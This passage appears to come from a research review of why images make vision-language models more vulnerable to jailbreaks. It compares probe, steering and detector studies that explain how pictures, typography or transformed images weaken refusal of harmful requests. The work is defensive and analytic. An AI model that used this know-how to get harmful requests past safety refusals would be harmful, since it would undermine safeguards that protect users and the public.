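where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. (A later equation in the paper has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) The difference in brackets is the reverse of the shift that a meaningless image causes. Adding it should cancel the effect of having an image while keeping what the original image shows. Unsafe responses became much rarer, which suggests that something in the shift matters for safety, but the method removes the shift as a whole and so cannot show which part.

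### A shift towards "safe"

Zou and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue more specifically that part of the shift points from unsafe requests towards safe ones, so the model represents a harmful request as safer than it is. They call this safety perception distortion.

Their unsafe inputs were 160 instructions from MM-SafetyBench, each paired with three kinds of image. They left out five categories, such as financial advice and political lobbying, where models answer most requests even as text. For the safe inputs, they took 160 instructions from LLaVA's own training data and varied them in a similar way. The model under study wrote the captions for the text-only versions after seeing both the request and the image.

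They then trained linear probes to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. In the middle layers, the approximate accuracies were:

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text with captions | Text with captions | 90% |
| Text with images | Text with images | 65% |
| Text with captions | Text with images | 60% |

Most of the errors in the last row were unsafe inputs classified as safe. The text-trained probe made this mistake on about 70% of the unsafe image inputs, while it classified about 95% of the safe ones correctly.

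A uniform shift cannot fully explain the 65% in the middle row. Suppose unsafe text inputs lie at −3 on some axis, safe ones at 3, and a probe's boundary at 0. If an image adds 4 to every input, the groups move to 1 and 7. The old probe now classifies everything as safe, but a new one with its boundary at 4 can separate the groups perfectly. A uniform shift would therefore have left the image-trained probe as accurate as the text-trained one. The image-trained probe's low accuracy means that images also made the two groups harder to tell apart, at least for a linear probe.

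One possible reason is that the image moves unsafe inputs further than safe ones, which would fit Zou and colleagues' account. Another is that the model failed to work out what the picture implied, and so never made a correct judgement for the image to distort. The text of these requests is neutral, so a model that missed the harm in the picture would represent safe and unsafe inputs similarly.

The safe and unsafe inputs come from different datasets, so a probe could succeed by recognizing differences in topic or style. This may have inflated the 90% figure. But it also makes the 65% figure more surprising, because some of those differences should have remained when images replaced the captions.

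Zou and colleagues also plotted the hidden states at layer 15 in two dimensions using t-SNE. Safe and unsafe text inputs formed separate groups, and most of the image inputs, safe or not, fell on the safe side of a line drawn between them. t-SNE is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours, and it distorts the rest of the space to do so. Distances between groups in the plot are therefore unreliable, and a straight boundary among the original hidden states may not appear as a straight line. The plot illustrates the probe results but adds little independent support for a shift in a particular direction.

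### Splitting the shift in two

As their safety direction $s$, Zou and colleagues used the difference of means between safe and unsafe text inputs. It points from unsafe to safe, the reverse of the refusal direction in Arditi and colleagues' work. They measure the modality-induced shift $m$ from the captioned version of an input to the version with the image, and split it into a part along $s$ and a remainder perpendicular to $s$:

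$$m_{\parallel} = \frac{m \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s, \qquad m_{\perp} = m - m_{\parallel}.$$

Zou and colleagues call the first part safety-relevant. They interpret the second as the image's content and other effects of adding an image.

With invented numbers, suppose that the safety direction is $s = (1, 0)$ and that states with a negative first component look unsafe. A harmful request with a caption has the state $(-2, 1)$, on the unsafe side. With the image instead of the caption, its state is $(1, 5)$, on the safe side. The shift is

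$$m = (1, 5) - (-2, 1) = (3, 4).$$

Since $m \cdot s = 3$ and $\|s\|^2 = 1$, the part of the shift along the safety direction is $(3, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0, 4)$. The cosine similarity between the shift and the safety direction is 0.6.

Their correction, ShiftDC, subtracts only the first part. In the example, $(1, 5)$ becomes $(-2, 5)$, which is back on the unsafe side and keeps the second component that came with the image. Ablating the safety direction would instead produce $(0, 5)$, which is on neither the safe nor the unsafe side.

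After the correction, the state's position along $s$ always equals that of the captioned version, here −2. ShiftDC therefore replaces the image's effect on the state along this one direction with the caption's effect. When Zou and colleagues asked the corrected models whether requests were harmful, their accuracy on image inputs rose to match their accuracy on text. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if the caption supplied information about harm that the model had not extracted from the image.

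### Does a larger shift mean more jailbreaks?

If the account is right, requests that shift further towards "safe" should succeed as attacks more often. Zou and colleagues tested this with four sets of harmful inputs: those that succeeded as attacks, those that failed, all the harmful image inputs together, and the harmful text requests with a blank image added. For each set, they averaged the shift, measured its cosine similarity with the safety direction, and compared that similarity with the attack success rate. The similarity was above 0.7 for inputs that succeeded and below 0.2 for inputs that failed.

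They describe the result as a clear positive correlation, but one of the four sets contains only successful attacks and another only failed ones, so their success rates are 100% and 0% by construction. A third set combines those two. This leaves mainly a comparison between successful and failed attacks, which may differ in other ways. Typography succeeds more often than generated pictures, so the successful set probably contains more of it, and the larger similarity might reflect the kind of picture.

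A high cosine similarity also doesn't mean the image inputs ended up among the safe ones. The shift and the safety direction both start from unsafe text inputs, so some agreement between them is likely. Suppose unsafe text lies at $(0, 0)$, safe text at $(2, 0)$ and image inputs at $(1, 1)$. The shift $(1, 1)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the safety direction, yet the image inputs are equally far from unsafe and safe text. The probe results are better evidence that most image inputs cross the boundary.

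There is also some evidence against a general shift towards safety. If any image made requests look safer to the model, generated pictures should raise attack success rates above those for plain text questions. When Zou and colleagues tested this on MM-SafetyBench, the average rose for LLaVA-1.6-34B (from 35.2% to 37.8%), was almost unchanged for Qwen-VL, and fell for the other three models. Even without the five categories that models answer anyway, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average fell from 22.5% to 17.7%, though it rose in some of the remaining eight categories. These results do not directly contradict the probe experiments, because the text questions here are not the captioned versions used there.

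### Is it the image or the caption?

All of Zou and colleagues' measurements depend on each caption being a fair equivalent of its image. But a caption can state a harm that the picture only suggests, such as by mentioning hacking when the picture shows someone at a computer. If the image contains harmful written words, the caption can repeat them as text, where the model's safety training applies most directly. When the caption is more explicit than the image, the measured shift combines the change from text to image with a change from stated to implied harm.

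The blank-image set avoids this difficulty because it keeps the harmful text the same and adds only an empty picture. Zou and colleagues report that the shift towards "safe" and the attack success rate were also both positive for this set. Along with Liu and colleagues' results, this suggests that an image can have some effect without hiding any harm. We cannot tell from this how much of the larger shift in the other sets has the same cause.

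It is also unclear how widely the account applies. Zou and colleagues tested their correction on five models but ran the probes on only two, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, both from 2023. All three models that Liu and colleagues studied use Vicuna. In newer models, a blank image can make little difference to the attack success rate, so the same kind of shift may be smaller or may no longer affect refusal.

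Even where an image does shift a harmful request towards "safe", the shift may not mean that the model perceives less harm. Like the refusal direction, which points the opposite way, the safety direction may track readiness to refuse as well as perceived harm. Zou and colleagues' own analysis of defensive prompts, which tell a model to check the image and request carefully before answering, also suggests this. Such a prompt moved hidden states towards "unsafe" in most layers, for harmless inputs as well as harmful ones. The prompt doesn't make a harmless request more dangerous, so it may have made the model readier to refuse instead. An image could make the model less ready to refuse while leaving its recognition of harm intact, which is close to what Wei and colleagues argue from requests whose text states the harm.

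## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and still not refuse?

Zou and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to a failure of perception, in which the image makes a harmful request look safer to the model than it is. Wei and colleagues argue that the model still recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. They call this the recognize-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis.

Some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues studied suggest that language models can recognise harm and still not refuse, even without an image. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of varying how much computation each token receives, used linear probes to detect harmful intent in hidden states. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probes detected danger at layer 20, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues claim that adding an image can cause the same failure.

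### The same harm in the text or in the picture

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Zou and colleagues used implicitly harmful inputs, while Wei and colleagues based their account on explicitly harmful ones to separate the effect of the image from the effect of rewording the text.

Wei and colleagues also measured attack success on both kinds of input, using the same type of picture for each: a generated scene combined with the harmful keyword as typography. The rates, in percent, were:

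| Model | HADES, explicit | HADES, implicit | MM-SafetyBench, explicit | MM-SafetyBench, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 | 67.0 | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 | 66.8 | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 | 67.7 | 73.1 | 47.7 |

Removing harmful content from the text lowered the attack success rate in five of the six comparisons, whereas the rate should have risen if pictures worked mainly by hiding harm. The exception was InternVL on HADES, where the rate more than doubled, so this model's refusals seem to depend heavily on harmful wording.

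A model that misunderstands a picture may give a vague answer, which the judges would count as safe. So the lower implicit rates don't mean that the models recognized the harm more often when only the picture showed it. In the explicit columns, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered more than 80% of requests that stated the harm in plain text, so jailbreaks don't depend on hiding the harm.

### Three groups of hidden states

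Wei and colleagues collected hidden states at the last input token to see how the models represent such requests. The harmful inputs were all the explicit prompts from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, each paired with three kinds of picture, for 7,290 inputs. For the benign inputs, they sampled 3,000 image-and-text examples from LLaVA's training data. They then divided the harmful inputs into those the model refused and those it answered.

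A principal component analysis of hidden states at layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B showed three groups. The first component separated benign inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated refused requests from jailbroken ones. Linear probes trained to sort hidden states into these groups had near-perfect F1 scores in the middle and deep layers. An F1 score is high only when a probe finds most of a group and most of its guesses for that group are correct. ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B gave similar results.

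Jailbroken requests formed their own group on the harmful side of the first component. If the image made harmful requests look safe, the jailbroken ones should have been among the benign requests, since the model answers both. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model represents the harm even when it answers.

Only part of this result bears on the dispute. The model computes the first word of its answer from the last token's hidden state, so in the deep layers that state has to differ between requests it will refuse and requests it will answer. Both accounts predict this, but they disagree about whether the hidden states also differ between jailbroken and benign requests. In that comparison, as in Zou and colleagues' probes, the two groups come from different datasets. The benign examples come from LLaVA's training data, while the harmful ones often have generated scenes or printed keywords,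 so a probe could tell them apart by the style of the picture.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) shows how large such an effect can be. One of its detectors, trained only on 414 harmless inputs, flags any input whose hidden states at layer 16 of LLaVA lie far from those of the training inputs. On a test set of three attack collections and new harmless inputs from the same source as the training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.994. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

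This detector was trained without harmful inputs, so it could only have learned to flag unfamiliar ones. The same paper tested another detector trained only on harmless data, with harmless inputs from new sources, such as questions about medical images. Its AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706, and only 57% of the inputs it flagged were harmful, compared with 95% before.

Text-only probes have a similar problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well as probes of hidden states. Their controlled experiments indicate that the probes learned trigger words and the form of instructions instead of harmfulness.

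Near-perfect separation from benign inputs is therefore weak evidence that Wei and colleagues' models recognized the harm, though it doesn't show that they failed to. A better comparison would pair each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one and use the same picture for both. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* makes the text part of this comparison, using pairs of prompts that are almost identical in meaning except that one is malicious. The prompts in each pair were easiest to separate in the middle layers of the vision-language models it tested, which makes it more plausible that such models represent harm stated in text.

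Reading the hidden states at the end of the instruction would also help, because Zhao and colleagues found the clearest signs of harmfulness there. Wei and colleagues looked only at the last input token, where signs of refusal may be stronger than signs of harmfulness.

### Warnings inside harmful answers

Jailbroken answers provide another kind of evidence. A model might give detailed help with hacking and then add that hacking is illegal. Wei and colleagues searched for such warnings in jailbroken answers to prompts from HADES, MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K, a set of 2,000 explicitly harmful prompts. A substantial fraction of the answers contained warnings, including answers to implicitly harmful inputs.

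The paper identifies warnings by keyword. Some of the keywords, such as "illegal" and "unethical", suggest that the model recognizes a problem. Others are stock phrases that could appear in any advice, such as "please note that", "it is important to note" and "it is essential to". In the paper's own example of a jailbroken answer, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection. The same answer ends by clearly stating that hacking is illegal, so the count mixes genuine warnings with phrases that warn of nothing. Counting the same phrases in answers to harmless requests would show how often the model uses them when there is no harm to recognize.

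The position of a warning also matters, because a model generates each word based on the words before it. A warning at the end may therefore be a reaction to the harmful text the model has just produced. It would show that the model can recognize the harm by that point, but not that it recognized the harm before the first word, when it failed to refuse. *HARC* computes harmfulness directions at both prompt and response tokens, which would be one way to track recognition over time, though its experiments use text-only models.

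In implicitly harmful inputs, the text doesn't state the harm, so a genuine warning, even a late one, means that the model recognised the harm from the picture at some stage. At least some of these jailbreaks are therefore not simple failures to understand the image.

### The jailbreak direction

Wei and colleagues next measured how far an image moves a request towards the jailbroken group. At each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state of refused harmful inputs from that of jailbroken ones and scaled the difference to length 1:

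$$d_{\text{jail}}^{\ell} = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}}^{\ell} - \mu_{\text{ref}}^{\ell}}{\|\mu_{\text{jail}}^{\ell} - \mu_{\text{ref}}^{\ell}\|}.$$

This is the jailbreak direction. The jailbreak-related shift is the projection of the modality-induced shift onto it,

$$s^{\ell}(x) = \Delta h^{\ell}(x) \cdot d_{\text{jail}}^{\ell},$$

where $\Delta h^{\ell}(x)$ is the change in hidden state when the image joins the same text. No caption replaces the image in the text-only version, so these measurements avoid the main difficulty with those of Zou and colleagues.

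For example, suppose a hidden state has three components: harm, readiness to answer and image content. A harmful request has the state $(4, 0, 0)$ as text and $(4, 3, 4)$ with an image, so the image shifts the state by $(0, 3, 4)$. If the jailbreak direction is $(0, 1, 0)$, the shift has a projection of 3 onto that direction and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The harm component stays at 4, as Wei and colleagues' hypothesis requires. If the image distorted the model's perception of harm, that component would fall.

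When the direction was computed from HADES, its cosine similarity with the shift was typically above 0.3 for jailbroken inputs and below 0.1 for benign ones. Projecting hidden states onto the direction also distinguished jailbroken from refused requests, with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers. This held for three explicitly harmful datasets and two implicitly harmful ones. Wei and colleagues then computed nine directions, one for each combination of three datasets and three kinds of picture. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, every pair of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

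A direction fitted to an outcome will separate the examples used to fit it even if the groups don't really differ. Suppose that we take two groups of $n$ points whose $D$ components are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Along the difference between their averages, the two groups will be centred near

$$+\sqrt{\frac{D}{2n}} \quad \text{and} \quad -\sqrt{\frac{D}{2n}}.$$

With 50 points in each group and 4,096 components, roughly the setting here, these values are $+6.4$ and $-6.4$, while the points in each group spread by only about 1. This apparently perfect separation would vanish on new points. Wei and colleagues' direction, however, works on datasets that weren't used to fit it, so it reflects something real about whether the model will answer.

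It is hard to say what the jailbreak direction measures. A model may represent the harmful requests it answers as less harmful than those it refuses, in which case the direction would partly measure that difference. Similar directions for explicit and implicit inputs don't settle the question either. The deep layers have to prepare an answer whether the model missed the harm or recognized it and failed to refuse, and this could make the directions similar in both cases.

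Intervening on the hidden states shows that the jailbreak direction affects behaviour. Removing the jailbreak-related shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered the attack success rate on HADES from 84.9% to 12.4%. Adding a shift in the jailbreak direction made the model answer between 67.7% and 80.1% of the harmful requests it had refused, depending on the strength. Adding a random shift of the same size made it answer at most 1.6% of them. But an intervention that made requests look less harmful to the model could also stop it refusing them, so these results are compatible with both accounts.

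Zhao and colleagues asked text-only models whether a request could cause harm while steering them, and the same test would help here. If adding a shift in the jailbreak direction made the model answer a harmful request, but it could still say the request was harmful, the case that it recognises harm without refusing would be much stronger.

### Why a more harmful picture makes matters worse

Wei and colleagues also use the jailbreak-related shift to explain why some pictures are more effective than others. They added different amounts of noise to the generated pictures in HADES while keeping the text explicit. As more of the harmful content became visible, both the shift and the attack success rate rose. They then ranked the five generated pictures that HADES has for each prompt by how closely each matched the text according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Closer matches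 produced larger shifts and more jailbreaks, even though every rank contained the same prompts.

The larger shift doesn't explain much by itself. Jailbroken requests have larger shifts than refused ones, so a set with a higher share of jailbreaks tends to have a larger average. If jailbroken requests averaged 0.4 and refused ones 0.1 regardless of the picture, a set with a 60% jailbreak success rate would average 0.28 and one with 80% would average 0.34.

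In these inputs, the text states the harm and the picture repeats it. A model that failed to refuse because it underestimated the harm should do better with this extra evidence, but judging by the success rates, LLaVA-1.5-7B did worse. One possible reason is that a matching picture makes the input more like the visual questions the model learned to answer during training. That would make it more likely to answer without changing its estimate of the harm. This explanation fits Wei and colleagues' account better than it fits a shift towards "safe". However, the result comes from only one model, and Liu and colleagues found on VLSafe that the content of the image sometimes hardly matters.

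### Refusal signals before the first word

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, looked for signs of refusal in the hidden states before the model answers. They started with a list of words, such as "sorry", that often appear when a vision-language model refuses harmful image-and-text prompts. A model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ to score every token in its vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues applied the same matrix to the last input token's hidden state at every layer. They added any refusal-related tokens among each layer's five highest-scoring to the list, and continued until they found few new ones.

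Their refusal vector $r$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, which is 1 if the token is on the list and 0 otherwise. The strength of the refusal signal at layer $\ell$ is

$$F_{\ell} = \cos(W_U h^{\ell},\, r).$$

To choose the layers, they compared this signal on six unsafe and six safe prompts. They kept the range where the difference was larger than at the final layer, which was layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B. The detector sums the signal over these layers and flags inputs with a high total.

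On LLaVA-1.6-7B, it separated attacks from harmless visual questions with an AUROC of 0.997 for MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 for FigStep, whose attacks print harmful text in the image. Results were slightly lower for CogVLM and lower again for Qwen-VL, which scored 0.910 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.764 on FigStep. Some refusal signal is therefore often present before the model responds, even when the harm is stated only in the image.

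This is only weak evidence that the models recognize the harm and then fail to refuse. The detector separates harmful inputs from harmless ones, but Wei and colleagues ask about the harmful inputs that a model answers. The token list also mixes words of apology, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with words for harm, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "criminal", so a high score could mean that the model recognizes harm, is preparing to refuse, or both.

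How the signal changes across layers gives more support to recognition without refusal. The difference between unsafe and safe prompts tended to grow in the middle layers and shrink towards the end, as if the model detected a problem and then partly lost that information. Jiang and colleagues also compared direct requests with indirect versions used as jailbreaks. The signal was strong for direct requests, even with a matching picture. It was weaker and peaked later for the indirect versions, and adding a generated picture delayed it further. Here the wording seems to matter more than whether there is an image.

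Other researchers found the detector less reliable. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* reports an AUROC of only 0.577 for it on FigStep with a LLaVA model, using a newer version of the harmless test set. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested it on HADES and on MML, an attack that transforms images, for example by mirroring or rotating them:

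| Model | HADES | MML |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.998 | 0.453 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.915 | 0.337 |
| CogVLM | 0.964 | 0.913 |

A value below 0.5 means that the attacks tended to have a weaker refusal signal than the harmless inputs. We would expect this if the model hadn't identified what the transformed image contained by the time it began to answer. But the value also depends on which harmless inputs are used. With a different set, the value for Qwen2.5-VL on MML rose from 0.337 to 0.576.

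Liang and colleagues' probes suggest that a model can partly recognise harm. They trained a probe at each layer to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones that no attack method had modified, then applied the probes to attacks. At most layers, the attacks looked, on average, more harmful than the safe inputs but less harmful than the ordinary unsafe ones. The images in both training groups came from the same generator, so image source cannot explain the probes' accuracy. However, the safe prompts were questions about images, while the unsafe ones were mostly instructions. The probes exceeded 90% accuracy as early as layer 4. Liang and colleagues suggest that visual information makes harm apparent earlier, but at that depth the probes may only have learned to tell questions from instructions.

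### Which explanation fits which input

For explicitly harmful inputs, the better explanation is that the model recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse, at least in LLaVA-1.5 and similar models. The text states the harm directly, the same model often refuses that text without an image, and adding a picture that repeats the harm makes the model more likely to answer. This explanation still needs a direct measurement of whether models recognize the harm in jailbroken requests, with harmless requests of the same form for comparison. The failure is also much rarer in some newer models. Wei and colleagues report attack success rates on explicit HADES prompts of 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, using the kind of picture that produced a rate of 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

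No single explanation covers implicitly harmful inputs. When the picture shows the harm clearly or spells it out, the model may recognize it only weakly. That would fit Zou and colleagues' finding that a probe trained on text often classifies unsafe image inputs as safe, and the intermediate position of the attacks in Liang and colleagues' probes. Some answers include genuine warnings, which suggests that in other cases the model recognizes the harm and answers anyway.

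Neither account applies when the picture doesn't convey the harm, because the model never recognizes any harm. Strengthening the link between recognition and refusal would do little in these cases, because the model first has to understand the picture.

Compositional inputs probably belong with these, though neither Zou and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues studied them separately. A model could have learned that mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous and still fail to connect the bottle in the photograph with the question in the text.

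## Why does a refusal direction learned from text become less reliable on images?

Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction can control refusal when language models respond to text. A multimodal model might use a different direction for images, or use the same one less effectively. Two 2026 studies support the second possibility but identify different problems. One finds that images move hidden states at right angles to the refusal direction, and that refused and answered requests then become harder to tell apart. The other finds that images move hidden states along the refusal direction, whether or not the images show anything harmful.

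### The text direction is still there

In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *The VLLM Safety Paradox*) computed a separate refusal direction for each input format in three models that accept text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. The directions were very similar, especially at the final layer.

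The final-layer similarity is less informative than it looks, because a direction so close to the output may only reflect the opening words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for this reason. The other comparison in the paper averages over the last third of the layers in two of the models, so it includes many of the layers they excluded.

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) compares the length of refusal vectors as well as their direction. Vectors computed from a single modality had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.97 with the text vector and were 0.85 to 1.01 times as long. For combinations of modalities, the similarities fell to 0.73 to 0.86, and the vectors were only 0.45 to 0.72 times as long as the text vector.

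The loss of length matters more than the change in angle. For example, a vector that is half as long as the text vector and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it extends only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as far along the text direction. The change in angle alone would have reduced this to 0.8, and the shortening alone to 0.5. If these vectors are differences of means, as refusal directions usually are, a shorter vector means that the two groups' averages are closer together.

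### Drift at right angles to refusal

To study this loss of separation, Guo and colleagues first ran each model on the 520 harmful text instructions in AdvBench. At each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for the instructions that the model answered from the average for those it refused:

$$r^{\ell} = \mu_{\text{refused}}^{\ell} - \mu_{\text{answered}}^{\ell}.$$

Both groups consist of harmful instructions. Wei and colleagues' jailbreak direction also uses two harmful groups, but it points the opposite way. Chat models answer few AdvBench instructions. Vicuna-7B answered about 3% of them in Zong and colleagues' tests, and at that rate the average for the answered instructions would be based on about 17 examples.

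For the effect of modality, they used Omni-SafetyBench, which expresses each of 972 harmful requests in 24 formats that involve images, audio, video and combinations of these. They took 472 of the requests and averaged the difference between the hidden state for each multimodal version, $x_o$, and that for the text version, $x_t$. Then they removed the part of this average that lies along the refusal direction:

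$$g_{\text{raw}}^{\ell} = \text{mean}\left[h^{\ell}(x_o) - h^{\ell}(x_t)\right], \qquad g^{\ell} = g_{\text{raw}}^{\ell} - \frac{g_{\text{raw}}^{\ell} \cdot r^{\ell}}{\|r^{\ell}\|^2}\, r^{\ell}.$$

The result, $g$, is the drift direction. Zou and colleagues split the shift in much the same way, but they attribute jailbreaks to the part along their safety direction. Guo and colleagues discard the corresponding part and study the remainder.

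### Measuring separation at a given amount of drift

Each input has a refusal coordinate and a drift coordinate, which are its projections onto the refusal and drift directions. Guo and colleagues take the harmful inputs whose drift coordinate falls within a narrow window and measure how well the refusal coordinate separates the ones the model refused from the ones it answered. They call this conditional refusal separability.

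It uses the silhouette score, a standard measure of how distinct two groups are. For one input, let $a$ be its average distance from the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance from the members of the other group. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and the separability is the average score over all inputs in the window. It is close to 1 for distinct groups and around 0 or below for groups that overlap.

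For example, suppose that in a window with little drift, two refused inputs have refusal coordinates of 7 and 9, and two answered inputs have coordinates of 1 and 3. The input at 7 is 2 away from the other refused input and on average 5 away from the answered ones, so its score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The average score over all four inputs is 0.66. If the refused inputs in a window with more drift are at 5 and 7 and the answered ones are at 3 and 5, the average score is −0.08.

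In all three models, separability fell and the attack success rate rose as drift increased. Guo and colleagues call this safety geometry collapse. The attack success rate covers only responses that a judge found to show an understanding of the request, so inputs the model plainly misread should not account for the rise.

This result calls for caution because drift varies mostly between input formats, with image-only inputs having the most. On the held-out part of the benchmark, attacks succeeded on 82% to 86% of image inputs, compared with 21% to 58% of audio inputs, but these formats may differ in ways that have nothing to do with drift. Comparing inputs with more and less drift within a single format would be a better test.

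The other reason is that separability can change even if neither group moves. Suppose refused inputs have an average silhouette score of 0.8 and answered ones 0.2, perhaps because the answered ones are more spread out. The overall average is then 0.68 if 20% of attacks succeed, but 0.32 if 80% do. The higher success rate could therefore cause some of the fall in separability.

### What happens when the drift is removed?

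An intervention avoids these problems, because it changes the drift while the inputs stay the same. Guo and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the drift direction from the hidden states at every layer while the model processed the input:

$$h^{\ell} \leftarrow h^{\ell} - \lambda g^{\ell}.$$

As $\lambda$ increased, attacks generally succeeded less often. In Qwen3-Omni, refused and answered inputs also became easier to separate again. Large values of $\lambda$ damaged general performance, presumably because the drift also carries information that the model needs to use the image or audio.

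Since $g$ is perpendicular to $r$, the subtraction doesn't change the component along the refusal direction at the layer where it happens. It can still affect refusal in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues found with perpendicular directions in text-only models.

The subtraction can also affect refusal in a less interesting way. Each layer adds its output to the state it receives, so an earlier subtraction carries forward, and the refusal direction can change between layers. Suppose this direction is $(1, 0)$ at one layer and $(0.8, -0.6)$ at the next. Subtracting $(0, 2)$ at the first layer leaves the projection onto the refusal direction unchanged there but raises it by 1.2 at the next layer, even if that layer computes nothing new. Guo and colleagues intervened at every layer, so small contributions of this kind could add up.

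They examined the later movement with a small intervention, using $\lambda = 0.1$. If $h_0^{\ell}$ is the original hidden state and $\tilde{h}^{\ell}$ the state after the drift has been reduced in earlier layers, the movement towards refusal is

$$S^{\ell} = \frac{(\tilde{h}^{\ell} - h_0^{\ell}) \cdot r^{\ell}}{\|r^{\ell}\|}.$$

In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, this movement grew through the middle and late layers for harmful inputs but changed little for benign ones. It was larger for harmful inputs that the model had originally answered than for those it had refused, possibly because the refused ones had less room to move. Guo and colleagues call the movement self-rectification and interpret it as the model regaining its ability to recognize harm. Their defence, ReGap, uses it to set the strength of the correction for each input.

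The intervention subtracts the same vector from harmful and benign inputs, so the carry-over effect can't explain why the model behaves differently on them. The later layers must respond differently to the two kinds of input. This is probably the paper's best evidence that drift interferes with the model's existing ability to tell harmful inputs from benign ones, although the two sets come from different datasets and may differ in more than harm.

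It is less clear that harmful inputs always move towards refusal. For ReGap, Guo and colleagues fitted a threshold on $S$ for each of nine combinations of model and input format, and treated inputs above it as showing strong recovery. All nine thresholds are negative, ranging from −0.14 to −8.0, and at least 97% of benign inputs fell below them. Nearly all benign inputs therefore moved away from refusal at the layers used for ReGap. The harmful inputs may have moved towards refusal or just moved away from it by less.

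### An offset along the refusal direction

The other study, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), reached its diagnosis while trying to use the text direction to make models safer. It computed the direction as the average hidden state for harmful text prompts that the model refused, minus the average for harmless ones that it answered. It then steered Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 along this direction while they captioned safe and unsafe images.

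Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every hidden state. Theirs amplifies whatever component the state already has along the refusal direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this doubles the component, so a state with a positive projection moves towards refusal and one with a negative projection moves away from it. The method therefore depends on safe and unsafe inputs lying on opposite sides of zero.

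In the vast majority of layers, steering made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so a direction learned only from text carries some information about images. But steering also made them refuse many safe images. At layer 10, it made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of the safe queries, although the model refuses almost none of them without steering.

To find out why, D'Incà and colleagues plotted Gemma's hidden states at another layer, where steering had produced the largest difference between refusals of safe and unsafe images. Both kinds of image projected strongly onto the refusal direction. Across the three models, the average cosine similarity with that direction was only slightly higher for unsafe images than for safe ones, and in Gemma the difference was close to zero.

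They concluded that any image in the input adds a large component along the refusal direction, regardless of what it shows. They estimated this component by averaging the hidden states for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content, and then subtracted the average from every image's hidden state, a step they call centring. After centring, unsafe images moved towards the refused text prompts in the plot, and safe ones moved towards the answered prompts.

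With invented numbers, suppose that an unsafe image has a projection of 5.2, a safe one 4.8, and the coloured images an average of 5.0. The steering rule with $\alpha = 1$ then has these effects:

| | Unsafe image | Safe image |
|---|---|---|
| Projection before centring | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Amount that steering adds | +5.2 | +4.8 |
| Projection after centring | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Amount that steering adds | +0.2 | −0.2 |

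Before centring, steering pushes both images strongly towards refusal. After centring, it pushes one towards refusal and the other away from it. These pushes are small, so the full method, MARS, enlarges the positive ones and leaves inputs with negative projections alone.

The difference between the two images is 0.4 both before and after centring. Centring moves the zero point and adds no information, so a linear probe with its boundary at 5.0 would have separated the original states equally well. The measured separation rises largely because it is calculated from cosine similarities, which divide by the length of the hidden state. If both states have length 10 before centring, their cosine similarities are 0.52 and 0.48, a difference of 0.04. If centring shortens them to length 0.5, the similarities become 0.4 and −0.4, a difference of 0.8.

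Removing centring from MARS shows that the zero point matters. Eight coloured images gave nearly the same results as 128. Without centring, the share of safe images refused rose from 7.3% to 99.2% in Molmo2 and from 10.3% to 63.9% in InternVL 3.5. In Gemma 3, which had shown the strongest misalignment, it rose only from 1.3% to 4.0%. Gemma 3's refusals of unsafe images fell from 43.3% to 26.4%, and its accuracy on a general image-understanding test fell by about nine points, so the misdirected steering may have disrupted its answers instead of turning them into refusals.

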